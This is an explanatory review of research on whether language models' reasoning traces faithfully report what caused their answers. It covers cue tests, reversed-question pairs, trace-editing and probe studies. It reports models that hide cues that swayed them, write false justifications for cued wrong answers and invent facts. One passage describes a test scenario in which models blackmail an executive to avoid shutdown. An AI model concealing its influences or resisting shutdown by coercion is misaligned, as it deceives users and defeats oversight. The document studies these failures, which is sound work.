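# What Explanations and Reasoning Traces Reveal About a Language Model's Answers

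## What counts as an explanation of a language model's answer?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program trained on a very large body of text that answers questions by writing text. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and almost all will give reasons afterwards if a user asks. Doctors, teachers, engineers and safety researchers read these texts to find out why a model answered as it did. Researchers disagree about how much the texts reveal about that, partly because people use the word "explanation" for several different things.

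### How a model comes to write reasons

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the user's question and whatever it has already written to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The same process produces both a page of reasoning and a one-word reply.

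A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its final answer. Write x for the question, r for the trace and y for the answer. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on explainable AI for mobile networks, sets out the process as a product of two probabilities:

p(r, y | x) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

The model first produces a trace from the question, then an answer from the question and the trace together. Because the trace comes first, it can influence the answer. But a detail of the question can affect the answer either through the trace or directly, and this two-step description doesn't specify how much each route contributes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the same two steps and warns that a coherent trace may still rationalise an answer that other factors produced.

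Training could in principle close this gap by rewarding accurate reports, but the best-known published recipes don't do this. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company trained a model called R1-Zero. For each question, the training program sampled 16 outputs, scored them, and adjusted the model to make outputs that scored above the group's average more likely. The score gave equal weight to whether the final answer passed a rule-based check, such as running submitted code against test cases, and whether the reasoning sat between the required markers. No part of the score depended on what the reasoning contained. The model's first-attempt score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces also grew longer and began to include checking and changes of approach that nobody had specified.

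So the reward shapes the trace by favouring text that leads to correct answers, but it doesn't favour accurate accounts of how the model reached them. Two traces that end in the same correct answer earn the same score, even if one misdescribes how the answer came about. For the finished R1 model, the developers added examples of readable reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language, and they judged helpfulness on the final summary alone. None of these additions rewards an accurate account either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the general point that people read text trained to accompany a process as a report on that process, though the training doesn't justify reading it that way.

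A trace can help a model without being a valid derivation. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial school mathematics problems in which a program can check every step. Although the models saw only valid traces in training, 31.6% of their correct answers on the hardest test problems, which were longer than any in training, came with invalid traces. More than half of those traces had correct syntax and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities in at least one step. Other models, trained on traces taken from unrelated problems, still correctly answered 82% of problems of familiar difficulty (mostly the short ones) without writing a single valid trace. These models are tiny by current standards, and the experiment measured only whether traces were valid. An invalid trace could still show what produced the answer, since the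 model might really have gone through the bad step.

### Four explanations of one diagnosis

In an invented case, a 62-year-old bus driver comes to the emergency department an hour after lifting a suitcase, with sudden, severe chest pain that goes through to his back. He has had high blood pressure for years, and the pressure in his left arm is 35 points lower than in his right. A doctor types this into a chatbot and asks for the most likely diagnosis. The chatbot correctly answers aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. The obvious alternative, a heart attack, is treated with blood-thinning drugs that could kill a man with a dissection, so the doctor has good reason to want an explanation.

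She might look at the reasoning trace, if the provider lets her see it. The model lists a heart attack as a possibility in the trace, then considers the back pain, compares the two arms and settles on dissection.

Or she might read the visible response, in which the chatbot gives the diagnosis and then a paragraph of reasons. This response need not match the trace. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) tests for one such mismatch, in which the model guesses in its trace and then presents the guess to the user as the result of careful derivation. The stated reasons can influence the diagnosis only if they come before it, because they then become part of the model's input. In an experiment on opinions about affordable housing, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that asking models for a rationale before the answer changed between one-fifth and more than one-third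 of the choices under study.

Suppose the doctor now types "why dissection?" The reply is a post-hoc explanation, because it comes after the answer, and a self-explanation, because the same model writes it. To produce it, the model runs the loop again over a longer text that already contains the diagnosis. This procedure doesn't require the reply to draw on whatever determined the diagnosis.

The last kind of explanation is a set of numbers computed by software outside the model. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple linear formula whose weights serve as importance scores for the words. SHAP gives each word a share of the output by averaging the difference the word makes across many combinations of the other words. Either might give "left arm" a high score and "bus driver" a score near zero. These scores are based on how the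 model behaves when the input changes, while the three texts don't have to be. The scores are still approximations, and *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a substitute model of the kind LIME fits may not truthfully explain the original.

### Faithful, plausible and correct

The standard vocabulary for judging explanations comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Whether the output is correct is a separate question. The bus driver's case shows how plausibility, faithfulness and correctness can occur without one another.

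| Reasons the model gives | What settled the answer | Answer | Plausible | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain through to the back, high blood pressure, unequal arm pressures | Those three findings | Dissection (right) | Yes | Yes |
| The same three findings | A first sentence identical to that of a much-reprinted exam question | Dissection (right) | Yes | No |
| The first sentence matches an exam question | That match | Dissection (right) | No | Yes |
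| Age, high blood pressure, chest pain | Those three facts | Heart attack (wrong) | Yes | Yes |
| Age, high blood pressure, chest pain | A triage note reading "?heart attack" | Heart attack (wrong) | Yes | No |

In the exam-question case with medical reasons, the diagnosis is right and every reason is true of the patient and medically sound, but the reasons played no part in the model's answer. The model would still have answered "dissection" if the two arm pressures had been equal, and it might have answered differently if the doctor had worded her first sentence another way. A reader can't distinguish this explanation from the one in the first row by the text alone.

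The wrong answers are instructive in another way. If age, blood pressure and chest pain really did produce "heart attack", the explanation is a good one to have, because the doctor can see at once that the arm pressures are missing. If the triage note produced it, she will waste her effort arguing with reasons that changed nothing. (How often written reasoning mentions a prompt like that note is something researchers have measured directly.)

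Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot tell from reading an explanation whether it is faithful, because anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also reject checking explanations against correct answers, since wrong answers have causes too.Fi­nally, they argue that an explanation can improve users' performance without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would do better at their task, although the highlights reflect nothing about how the system decides. As an example of real danger, they describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful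 explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

Consistent reasoning is also a poor guide to correctness. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026, *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*) scored traces from seven models on four sets of questions for contradictions between consecutive sentences. Across the 28 combinations of model and question set, this consistency had no statistically significant correlation with the share of correct answers.

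Reading an explanation is not enough to judge whether it is faithful, so faithfulness has to be tested another way. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rested on three assumptions, which they set out without endorsing. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model decides similarly on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. On that assumption, if a model answers "dissection" for two nearly identical patients but the explanations cite quite different findings, the method of explanation is unfaithful. The third is that some parts of an input matter more than others and contribute independently, so deleting the supposedly important words should change the answer. Tests based on these assumptions are better at exposing unfaithful explanations than at certifying faithful ones. Because an explanation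 simplifies, it will deviate somewhere from the process it describes, and a determined critic will find where. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, assessed for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

### Justifying an answer and reporting its cause

This standard may be too demanding. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, argues that "why did you say that?" is rarely a request for mechanism. The person asking wants reasons that, if true, would make sense of the answer. A doctor explaining a diagnosis, for example, talks about arm pressures and doesn't need to describe her own neurons. A model produces its reply to "why?" through further next-token prediction, but on Choi's view the reply is correct in the same sense as any other causal explanation if it fits the structure of the subject. *Critique of impure reason*,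 an eLife review of medical language models, expresses a related practical hope that clinicians can use the reasons a model gives for a recommendation to find where it and the human expert disagree.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposing view. Under its definition, a trace is faithful only if it meets three conditions. The trace must be procedurally sound, meaning that it follows the field's proper standards of reasoning. Its steps must be causally relevant. The step "the arm pressures differ" fails this condition if the model still answers "dissection" after the step is changed to "the arm pressures are equal". The trace must also be complete, disclosing all the causal factors that matter, although it need not match the internal computation item by item. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object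 to this last condition, arguing that a trace that leaves something out is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful.

In a revised version of the paper, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate the relevance of individual steps from the dependence of the conclusion on the reasoning as a whole, which makes four conditions. They also concede that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly. They are right, since a trace that accurately reports a model's mistake is faithful, but the concession is hard to reconcile with their continued claim that all four conditions are jointly necessary.

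Choi's comparison with people is weaker than it seems. He treats domain-level reasons and a read-out of internal activity as the only options, but "the unequal arm pressures decided it" is a causal claim that can be true or false of this model on this case, even though it doesn't mention the model's internals. Barez and colleagues ask for roughly this in the 2026 version of their paper, an idealised causal account that leaves out most of the computation. They also answer the comparison with people directly. In critical settings, investigators can check a person's account against documents and other evidence. Training can push a model, deliberately or by accident, to keep its objectives out of its written reasoning. And researchers may examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, in a way that law and morality forbid with a human brain.

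Researchers often confuse a model's justification for an answer with the cause of that answer. Barez and colleagues used a language model to help sort 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods, and found that 217 relied on traces as an account of the model's internal computation. Among the 35 medical papers, 14 did so.

### Which kind a reader needs

A justification is often enough for the doctor examining the bus driver, because she can measure the arm pressures again, order a scan and compare the reasons with what she knows of dissections. Barez and colleagues grant that a model could copy its diagnosis from similar training cases, explain it from the textbook, and still help a doctor understand and verify the answer. But she should not treat the reasons as evidence that the model weighed the arm pressures. Barez and colleagues worry that people in high-stakes settings will do exactly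 this, and that convincing textbook explanations will keep them from noticing systematic errors.

A hospital that wants to know whether the chatbot treats women with chest pain differently needs a report of what caused its answers. If the patient's sex changed the answer, a justification is unlikely to mention it, because sex alone would be a poor medical reason for the diagnosis. A more persuasive justification makes the bias harder to find. Developers trying to fix a wrong answer also need to know its causes, so that they can tell whether to look at how the model handles blood pressure or triage notes.

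Predicting the model's answer to the next case requires the most from an explanation. Suppose another patient arrives with the same pain and the same unequal pressures, but the doctor opens her description with a different sentence. If she thought the model's medical reasons caused its first answer, she will expect "dissection" again. But the match with the exam question produced that answer, and the new wording removes the match. A partial report of causes could also mislead her, because the factor it omits may be the one that differs between the two patients. Barez and colleagues tie prediction to completeness for this reason.

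## Does the written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

In the bus driver's case, a triage note reading "?heart attack" could change the chatbot's answer without appearing in its reasoning trace. His doctor can't detect this from one reply, because she doesn't know what the model would have answered without the note. Researchers can test for it by asking the same question with and without such a note. If the answer changes, they check whether the trace mentions the note.

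### The cue test

Researchers call the added text a cue, or a hint. Most of them use multiple-choice questions, where a change of answer is easy to spot, and proceed in four steps:

1. Put the question to the model and record its answer.
2. Choose a different option and ask again with a cue pointing to it, such as a line stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the question only if the model has switched to the cued option.
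4. Read the trace from the second attempt and decide whether it discloses the cue. Another language model usually does this reading.

The result is a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = (switches to the cued option whose trace discloses the cue) ÷ (all switches to the cued option)

Most papers call this figure a faithfulness score, which is a larger claim.

Some switches have nothing to do with the cue. A model that picks its tokens partly at random may answer differently the second time anyway, and if it happens to land on the cued option, a trace that leaves out the cue is accurate. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, estimate how often this happens from the switches that land on options nobody cued. Let n be the number of options, p the share of questions on which the model switches to the cued option, and q the share on which it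 switches to some other option. Stray switches then account for about q/(n − 2) per option, and the share of cued switches that the cue really caused is

α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) · p)

The corrected disclosure rate is the raw rate divided by α, with a ceiling of 100%.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each. When researchers add cues, it switches to the cued option on 240 questions and to one of the two remaining options on 80. Of the 240 traces, 60 mention the cue, so the raw rate is 25%. The other 80 switches average 40 per option, which suggests that about 40 of the 240 would have happened without any cue. Subtracting those leaves about 200, so the adjusted rate is 60 out of 200, or 30%.

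The correction assumes that answer changes that the cue didn't cause are spread evenly over the options. This is a poor assumption when the cue points to the right answer, because a model that got the question wrong the first time may solve it on its own the second time. Cues that point to a wrong answer therefore give a cleaner test.

### How often models disclose a cue

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), before companies began selling models trained specifically to reason. Some of their cues were answers suggested by a supposed expert. Others were patterns in the solved examples before the question, such as the correct option always being in the same position. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these cues systematically changed the models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the written reasoning didn't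 mention them.

Chen and colleagues then tested two models trained for reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Their cues included the professor's opinion, invented metadata containing an answer, and a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and could decide whether to use the answer it found there. Anthropic, whose researchers ran the study, reports that Claude disclosed the cue in 25% of cases on average and R1 in 39%. For the group of cues that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Both models tended to disclose cues less often on harder questions.

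The researchers also tried to increase disclosure by rewarding an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for solving hard mathematics and coding problems. They hoped that it would come to rely more on its written reasoning and so reveal more in it. Disclosure rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, they rewarded the model for choosing the wrong answers that cues pointed to. It learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings it disclosed the cue in under 2% of cases. One would expect this when the reward depends only on the answer.

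Anthropic acknowledges that the set-up was contrived. In particular, the questions were easy enough that the models didn't need to write out their reasoning. On harder tasks, a model may have to reveal what it relied on.

Young ran the test on a much wider range of models: 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from nine families. Each model answered 498 questions, some on general academic subjects and some on graduate-level science, with six kinds of cue pointing to wrong answers. One kind only reordered the options and seldom changed an answer. The other five produced 10,276 switches, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, classified 69.7% of the traces as disclosing the cue. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size made little difference, and two models with 32 billion parameters each were almost 25 percentage points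 apart.

R1, one of the 12, had a rate of 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the new cues were more explicit, that the version of R1 may have changed, and that the judge's criteria for disclosure were broader. The correction for stray switches can't explain the gap, since it only raises rates and Young didn't apply it.

The choice of judge alone can move the result a long way. For a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 traces by three methods. A search for telltale phrases such as "the professor suggested" gave 74.4%. Sending the traces without such a phrase to a panel of three language models raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions to decide whether the answer depended on the cue, gave 69.7%. The differences were concentrated in two kinds of cue:

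| Cue | Switches | Disclosed, by phrase search and panel | Disclosed, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor believes the answer is C | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| You chose C in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata lists C as the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects C | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer, C, without authorisation | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

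A model might note in its trace that a professor favours C, say it will work through the problem independently, and then arrive at C. A phrase search counts this as disclosure, but a judge looking for dependence on the cue doesn't, because the trace presents the answer as the model's own work. With the professor cue, 883 traces passed the looser standard and failed the stricter one, and only two did the reverse. The choice of standard also changes the models' ranking, with Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 by the looser standard and seventh by the stricter. The stricter standard is closer to the question of what changed the answer. However, a trace that mentions the professor at least warns the reader about the cue, and the percentage that pass the stricter standard doesn't show how many of the other traces do this.

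Young also compared the traces with the visible responses, using a cruder keyword search. About 87.5% of traces mentioned the cue, against 28.6% of visible responses. The figures were 93.0% and zero for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and 95.5% and 72.5% for R1. Young calls this suppression, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. A visible response to a multiple-choice question can be very short, and a model that was never trained to report its influences there will usually leave them out along with most of its other reasoning. But if the doctor sees only the visible response, she will still miss most of the cues that the trace would have shown her.

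Newer Claude models follow wrong cues less often than the ones Chen and colleagues tested, which leaves fewer switched answers to examine. Other recent work has moved to cues that models meet in practice. For example, an assistant with access to a user's email can infer her politics and slant its answers to match. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on scenarios such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue was evidence of the user's leanings, which came either in her own message or through a tool (software that fetches material for the model). It was either a plain summary of her leanings or raw emails, notes or browsing history from which the model had to infer them. They counted a trace as disclosing the cue's influence only if it stated a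 decision to tailor the answer.

All 15 models disclosed the cue less often when it came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer the leaning. Moving the same text from the user's message to a tool result lowered the disclosure rate by 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and by 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The 11 models that also had to identify the leaning from the cue alone did so more than 80% of the time, so they hadn't simply missed it. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between user messages and tool results by at most 7 points. Because each issue had two sides and only about half of the answers took the cued one, some answers may have matched the cue by coincidence. But the wording was identical in the user's message and the tool result, and the disclosure rate still fell in every model. Readers of traces should therefore expect to miss more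 than the older tests suggest when a model gathers its own information.

### Contradictions without a planted cue

A model might fail to mention planted cues and still report its ordinary reasoning accurately. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfaithfulness without planted cues by asking models pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" One answer must be yes and the other no.

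When asked whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. Asked in a separate conversation whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it didn't mention hemispheres, argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and wrongly answered no again. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. Each trace looks reasonable alone, but together they suggest that the model leaned towards "no" on questions with this wording and produced an argument to fit.

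The dataset had 4,834 such pairs, and each model answered every question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two versions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to the whole group of similar questions had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5%. The model also had to do worse on the version whose correct answer went against that lean. The last two conditions tie the error to a general bias, so a pair doesn't count just because the model is ignorant about one river.

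GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. DeepSeek R1 was at 0.37% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning allowance had two unfaithful pairs, or 0.04%.

Some of these contradictions may be recall errors, since changing the order of a question may change which facts a model recalls. A trace that cites a wrongly recalled fact can still be a faithful account of how the model went wrong. In a typical model, about half of the flagged pairs differed only in the facts they cited, as when the model gave the same film two release dates. Arcuschin and colleagues think these changes are too selective to be recall errors, but the roughly 18% of pairs in which the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed are better evidence of unfaithful reasoning. The researchers also found signs of the bias in the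 models' activations before the reasoning began.

The low rates mean that the best models seldom let a lean towards yes or no override what they know about rivers and films. Newer models don't always have lower rates, however. Without extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 1.84%, against 0.45% for its predecessor. Some of the difference in rates also comes from caution. On 27.1% of questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the short allowance failed to give a clear answer at least once in ten tries. With a much longer allowance this fell to 6.5%, but the number of unfaithful pairs rose slightly because the model invented reasons to answer questions it had previously declined. Stricter screening for ambiguous questions also lowered the rates, which had been between 3.2% and 19.6% in earlier versions of the dataset.

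The 0.04% rate on the reversed questions can't be compared directly with the 75% of cases in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to disclose a planted cue. The cue test measures how often the trace mentions the cue, counting only answers that the cue changed. The 0.04% is a share of all question pairs, including the great majority in which no bias overrode the facts. A model could score close to zero on the reversed questions and still never mention its biases in the rare cases where they decide the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues also point out that consistent answers don't prove that the traces are faithful, since a model can be right both times for reasons it doesn't write down.

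The same researchers also looked at proofs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working without extended reasoning on a problem from the Putnam university mathematics competition, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, found that it failed, and said that "careful examination" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The final answer was correct, but when the researchers showed the step to the same model in a new conversation, it classified the step as invalid. The invalid step alone might be an honest record of bad reasoning, but the model also referred to an examination that appears nowhere in the trace, which is hard to defend as an honest record.

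Models also show biases that matter more in practice, in decisions about people. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose details that might affect decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. They then generated versions of each application with and without the detail and gave both to seven models. In one pair of loan applications, adding one sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The finances were identical, but the model called the debt an insurmountable concern in one trace and said good credit outweighed it in the other. It didn't give religion as a reason in either. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and where the decision flipped, it cited religion in 12.4% of responses.

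Here too, some flips have causes other than religion. The model may decide a borderline application differently on a second reading, in which case omitting religion from the trace is correct. The 3.7-point imbalance is good evidence that religion influenced the decisions as a whole, but it doesn't show which applicants were affected. The disclosure figure therefore includes both flips caused by religion and flips with other causes.

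### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava object to treating incomplete traces as unfaithful, and they mainly criticize the cue test. They argue that a model's computation is spread across many parts of the network at once, so an account of it in sentences has to leave things out. Meek and colleagues (2025) also distinguish incompleteness from unfaithfulness. According to Young's summary, they showed that a model's reasoning can appear faithful yet be hard to monitor because it omits key factors.

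To support their case, Zaman and Srivastava generated many traces for each question. They reasoned that if a model omits the cue only because each trace is selective, some of its other traces should mention it. For Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, the chance that at least one trace in 16 mentioned the professor was close to 90%. For two other small models it stayed below 50%, and for cues hidden in metadata or visual marks it hardly rose as more traces were added.

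This is weak evidence. If each trace independently had a 15% chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of 16 traces would mention him 93% of the time. But a doctor usually reads only one trace, which would omit him 85% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random disclosure should produce similar growth for every kind of cue, but a cue that models almost never mention will give a nearly flat line however many traces one draws. Their automatic judge was also poor. Only 36% of the traces it marked as disclosing a cue actually disclosed one, and it found only 31% of the traces that did.

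They also suggest that lack of space explains many omissions. In Anthropic's study of two models, traces that left out the cue were on average substantially longer than traces that disclosed it, which is evidence against that explanation, at least for those models.

Their other experiment is more persuasive. They took traces that a model had written under the influence of a cue but that didn't mention it, and attached them to the original question with the cue removed. The cued answer became more likely. So the trace wasn't mere decoration added to a settled answer, because it carried part of the cue's influence. (In many cases the cue also had a direct effect when the trace stayed fixed.)

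But a trace can affect the answer and still mislead its reader. The professor's opinion may lead a model to write a one-sided case for C, and that case may then lead it to choose C, without anything in the trace revealing why it was one-sided. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) notes that an answer can depend on a trace that omits important information from the prompt, and therefore counts completeness as part of faithfulness. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) likewise treats incompleteness as one type of unfaithfulness. So the disagreement is partly about what "faithfulness" means. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that most practical purposes don't require establishing faithfulness, and that what matters is how much a reader can detect. An undisclosed cue is a failure by that measure, however faithfulness is defined.

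Zaman and Srivastava are right that a trace's failure to mention a cue proves little by itself, so we should also look at what the trace says instead. Anthropic describes a medical question about which of four things increases the risk of cancer, with a cue pointing to fish, the wrong answer. The model writes a long, false argument that fish is correct. A need for brevity doesn't explain this, since mentioning the cue would have taken less space.

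The bus driver's triage note is a harder case. Suppose that without the note, the model also compared his arms and diagnosed a dissection. With the note, the trace lists his age, blood pressure and chest pain and ends with a diagnosis of a heart attack. Everything in the trace is true, and the three facts may well have contributed to the diagnosis. But the trace presents them as enough to settle it, even though the model had the same facts without the note and reached a different diagnosis.

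## Does the answer depend on the reasoning the model writes?

Comparing the chatbot's answers with and without the triage note shows that the note changed the diagnosis. The comparison doesn't show whether the model would have answered "heart attack" without writing the sentences about the bus driver's age and blood pressure. To find out, researchers alter the reasoning trace and check whether the answer changes.

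### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the trace

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes four tests that later work often revisits. The team ran them at Anthropic on a chat model with 175 billion parameters. The model answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and its reasoning traces averaged only four sentences.

| Change to the trace | If the results stay the same | If they change |
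|---|---|---|
| Cut it off partway and ask for the answer | The model had probably settled on its answer by then | The missing sentences mattered |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue from there | The model ignored the mistake or recovered from it | The answer depends on what the trace contains |
| Have another model reword it | The ordinary meaning of the text does the work | The exact wording carried information that readers can't see |
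| Replace it with a row of dots | The extra computation helped, whatever the text contained | The content of the text helped |

The results varied widely between tasks. The trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. One algebra problem described a population in which 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly answered that 7.2% of the population owns at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model continued the reasoning and got 6%, which wasn't among the options, and then chose 4.67%. Rewording the traces barely affected accuracy, and replacing them with rows of dots was no better than having no trace.

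On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a more capable model relies on the trace less because it can often answer confidently without it.

These tests measure whether an answer depends on the trace, which isn't the same as whether the trace is faithful. An answer can depend on a trace that misleads its reader, like the one-sided case for the professor's option. A trace can also be faithful without affecting the answer. A model might recognise a dissection at once from three findings and then list them accurately, and cutting the list wouldn't change the answer. Lanham and colleagues accept that a trace can be faithful even if the answer was settled in advance, and that they had no separate way to see how the model reached its answers. Zaman and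 Srivastava nevertheless use a version of the dots test to measure faithfulness. They count a trace as faithful if replacing all of it with an ellipsis changes the answer.

It can also be hard to decide what answer should follow from edited reasoning. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which the written steps determine the answer. In one task, a model marks each item of a chemistry rubric true or false and then grades the student, so flipping one item implies a particular new grade. Qwen3-235B, the largest of the 12 models tested, gave the grade implied by its own rubric 83% of the time, and did just as well with edited rubrics. When it predicted the output of a short computer program, its answers matched its own step-by-step record 74% of the time but matched an edited record only 17% of the time. The model could still see the program and work out the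 output from that. Such gaps mostly disappeared when a software tool calculated the result from the written steps, because the model then had no other way to reach the answer.

Handwritten edits may also understate how much a model depends on its trace. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (*Thought Branches*, 2025) studied a fictional scenario in which an AI system reads company emails, learns that an executive plans to shut it down, and can blackmail him over an affair. Inserting handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns barely changed how often models chose blackmail. The researchers then had the model generate many possible next sentences and picked ones with the same meanings. These sentences had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. The handwritten sentences often fitted the surrounding text badly, and the models ignored them or soon overrode them.

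### Does an early answer make the rest idle?

Cutting a trace short shows what a model would answer at that point, but it forces the model to answer earlier than it otherwise would. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, avoids this. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B to predict which of four options the model would eventually choose. Probes that used one token at a time performed close to chance, so the researchers used a kind that combines the activations from all the tokens so far and learns which ones to weight most heavily. This probe gives a probability for each option at each point in the trace.

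They compared the probe's predictions with two others. One was the answer R1 gave when they interrupted its reasoning and forced it to answer. The other came from a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the trace up to that point and named the answer it indicated, if any. On general-knowledge questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted R1's final choice with high accuracy from the start, well before Gemini could. On graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together.

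The researchers measured how much faster the reader's accuracy rose than the probe's. A difference near zero means that the text and the activations became informative at about the same rate. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS, the gap between question types was smaller, with differences of 0.435 on recall questions and 0.227 on hard ones, so its text lagged somewhat behind its activations even on hard questions.

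One recall question asked what people meant by "New World Order". The probe gave R1's eventual answer a probability above 90% before the model had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. A reader would take it as a sign of uncertainty, though there was very little. The reader would also identify the answer later than the probe did, but that delay is not itself a fault, since many honest arguments put the conclusion last.

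In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text a model writes after committing to an answer affects its accuracy. They studied nine open models and counted a model as committed once the probability of the correct answer, estimated from its activations, exceeded 30%, which is a low threshold. When they replaced later text with text from elsewhere, at steps where this probability was barely changing, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. They also report that the committed answer never changed during these steps, but this is less informative because they had chosen steps where the probability was stable.

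Much of this text may be worth writing even if it has no effect on the answer in the trace where it appears. A check that finds nothing wrong leaves the answer unchanged, but occasionally a check finds an error. In an example from Boppana and colleagues about the programming language Python, R1 first favoured an answer that was right for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. Then R1 noticed that the question specified Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. Stopping R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on the recall questions and kept 97% of the accuracy. Some of the lost accuracy presumably came from errors that the rest of the trace would have caught, although the probe's own mistakes may account for part of it.

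R1's hesitations weren't merely for show either, since they were less common when the probe was confident throughout. R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation 20 times per 1,000 steps in those traces, compared with about 45 in ordinary ones. However, the researchers found no consistent relationship between when the probe's prediction shifted and when the model wrote that it had changed its mind.

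An early answer can also distort the reasoning that follows. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* describes experiments in which researchers altered the activations of Gemma-2 9B, a small Google model, to push it towards a wrong answer before it began reasoning. This changed both its reasoning and its answers, and the model sometimes invented facts to support the wrong answer instead of checking it.

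### Measuring the effect of a single step

A probe follows the answer through a trace but doesn't show which sentences moved it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure this by resampling, which means generating many continuations from the same point. They define the importance of a step as

importance = P(final answer | trace up to and including the step) − P(final answer | trace before the step)

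where "final answer" means the one the model originally gave. To estimate the two probabilities, they generate 50 continuations from each point and count how many end in that answer. The second probability doesn't come from deleting the step. The model simply writes whatever it would write next, which may be much the same thing.

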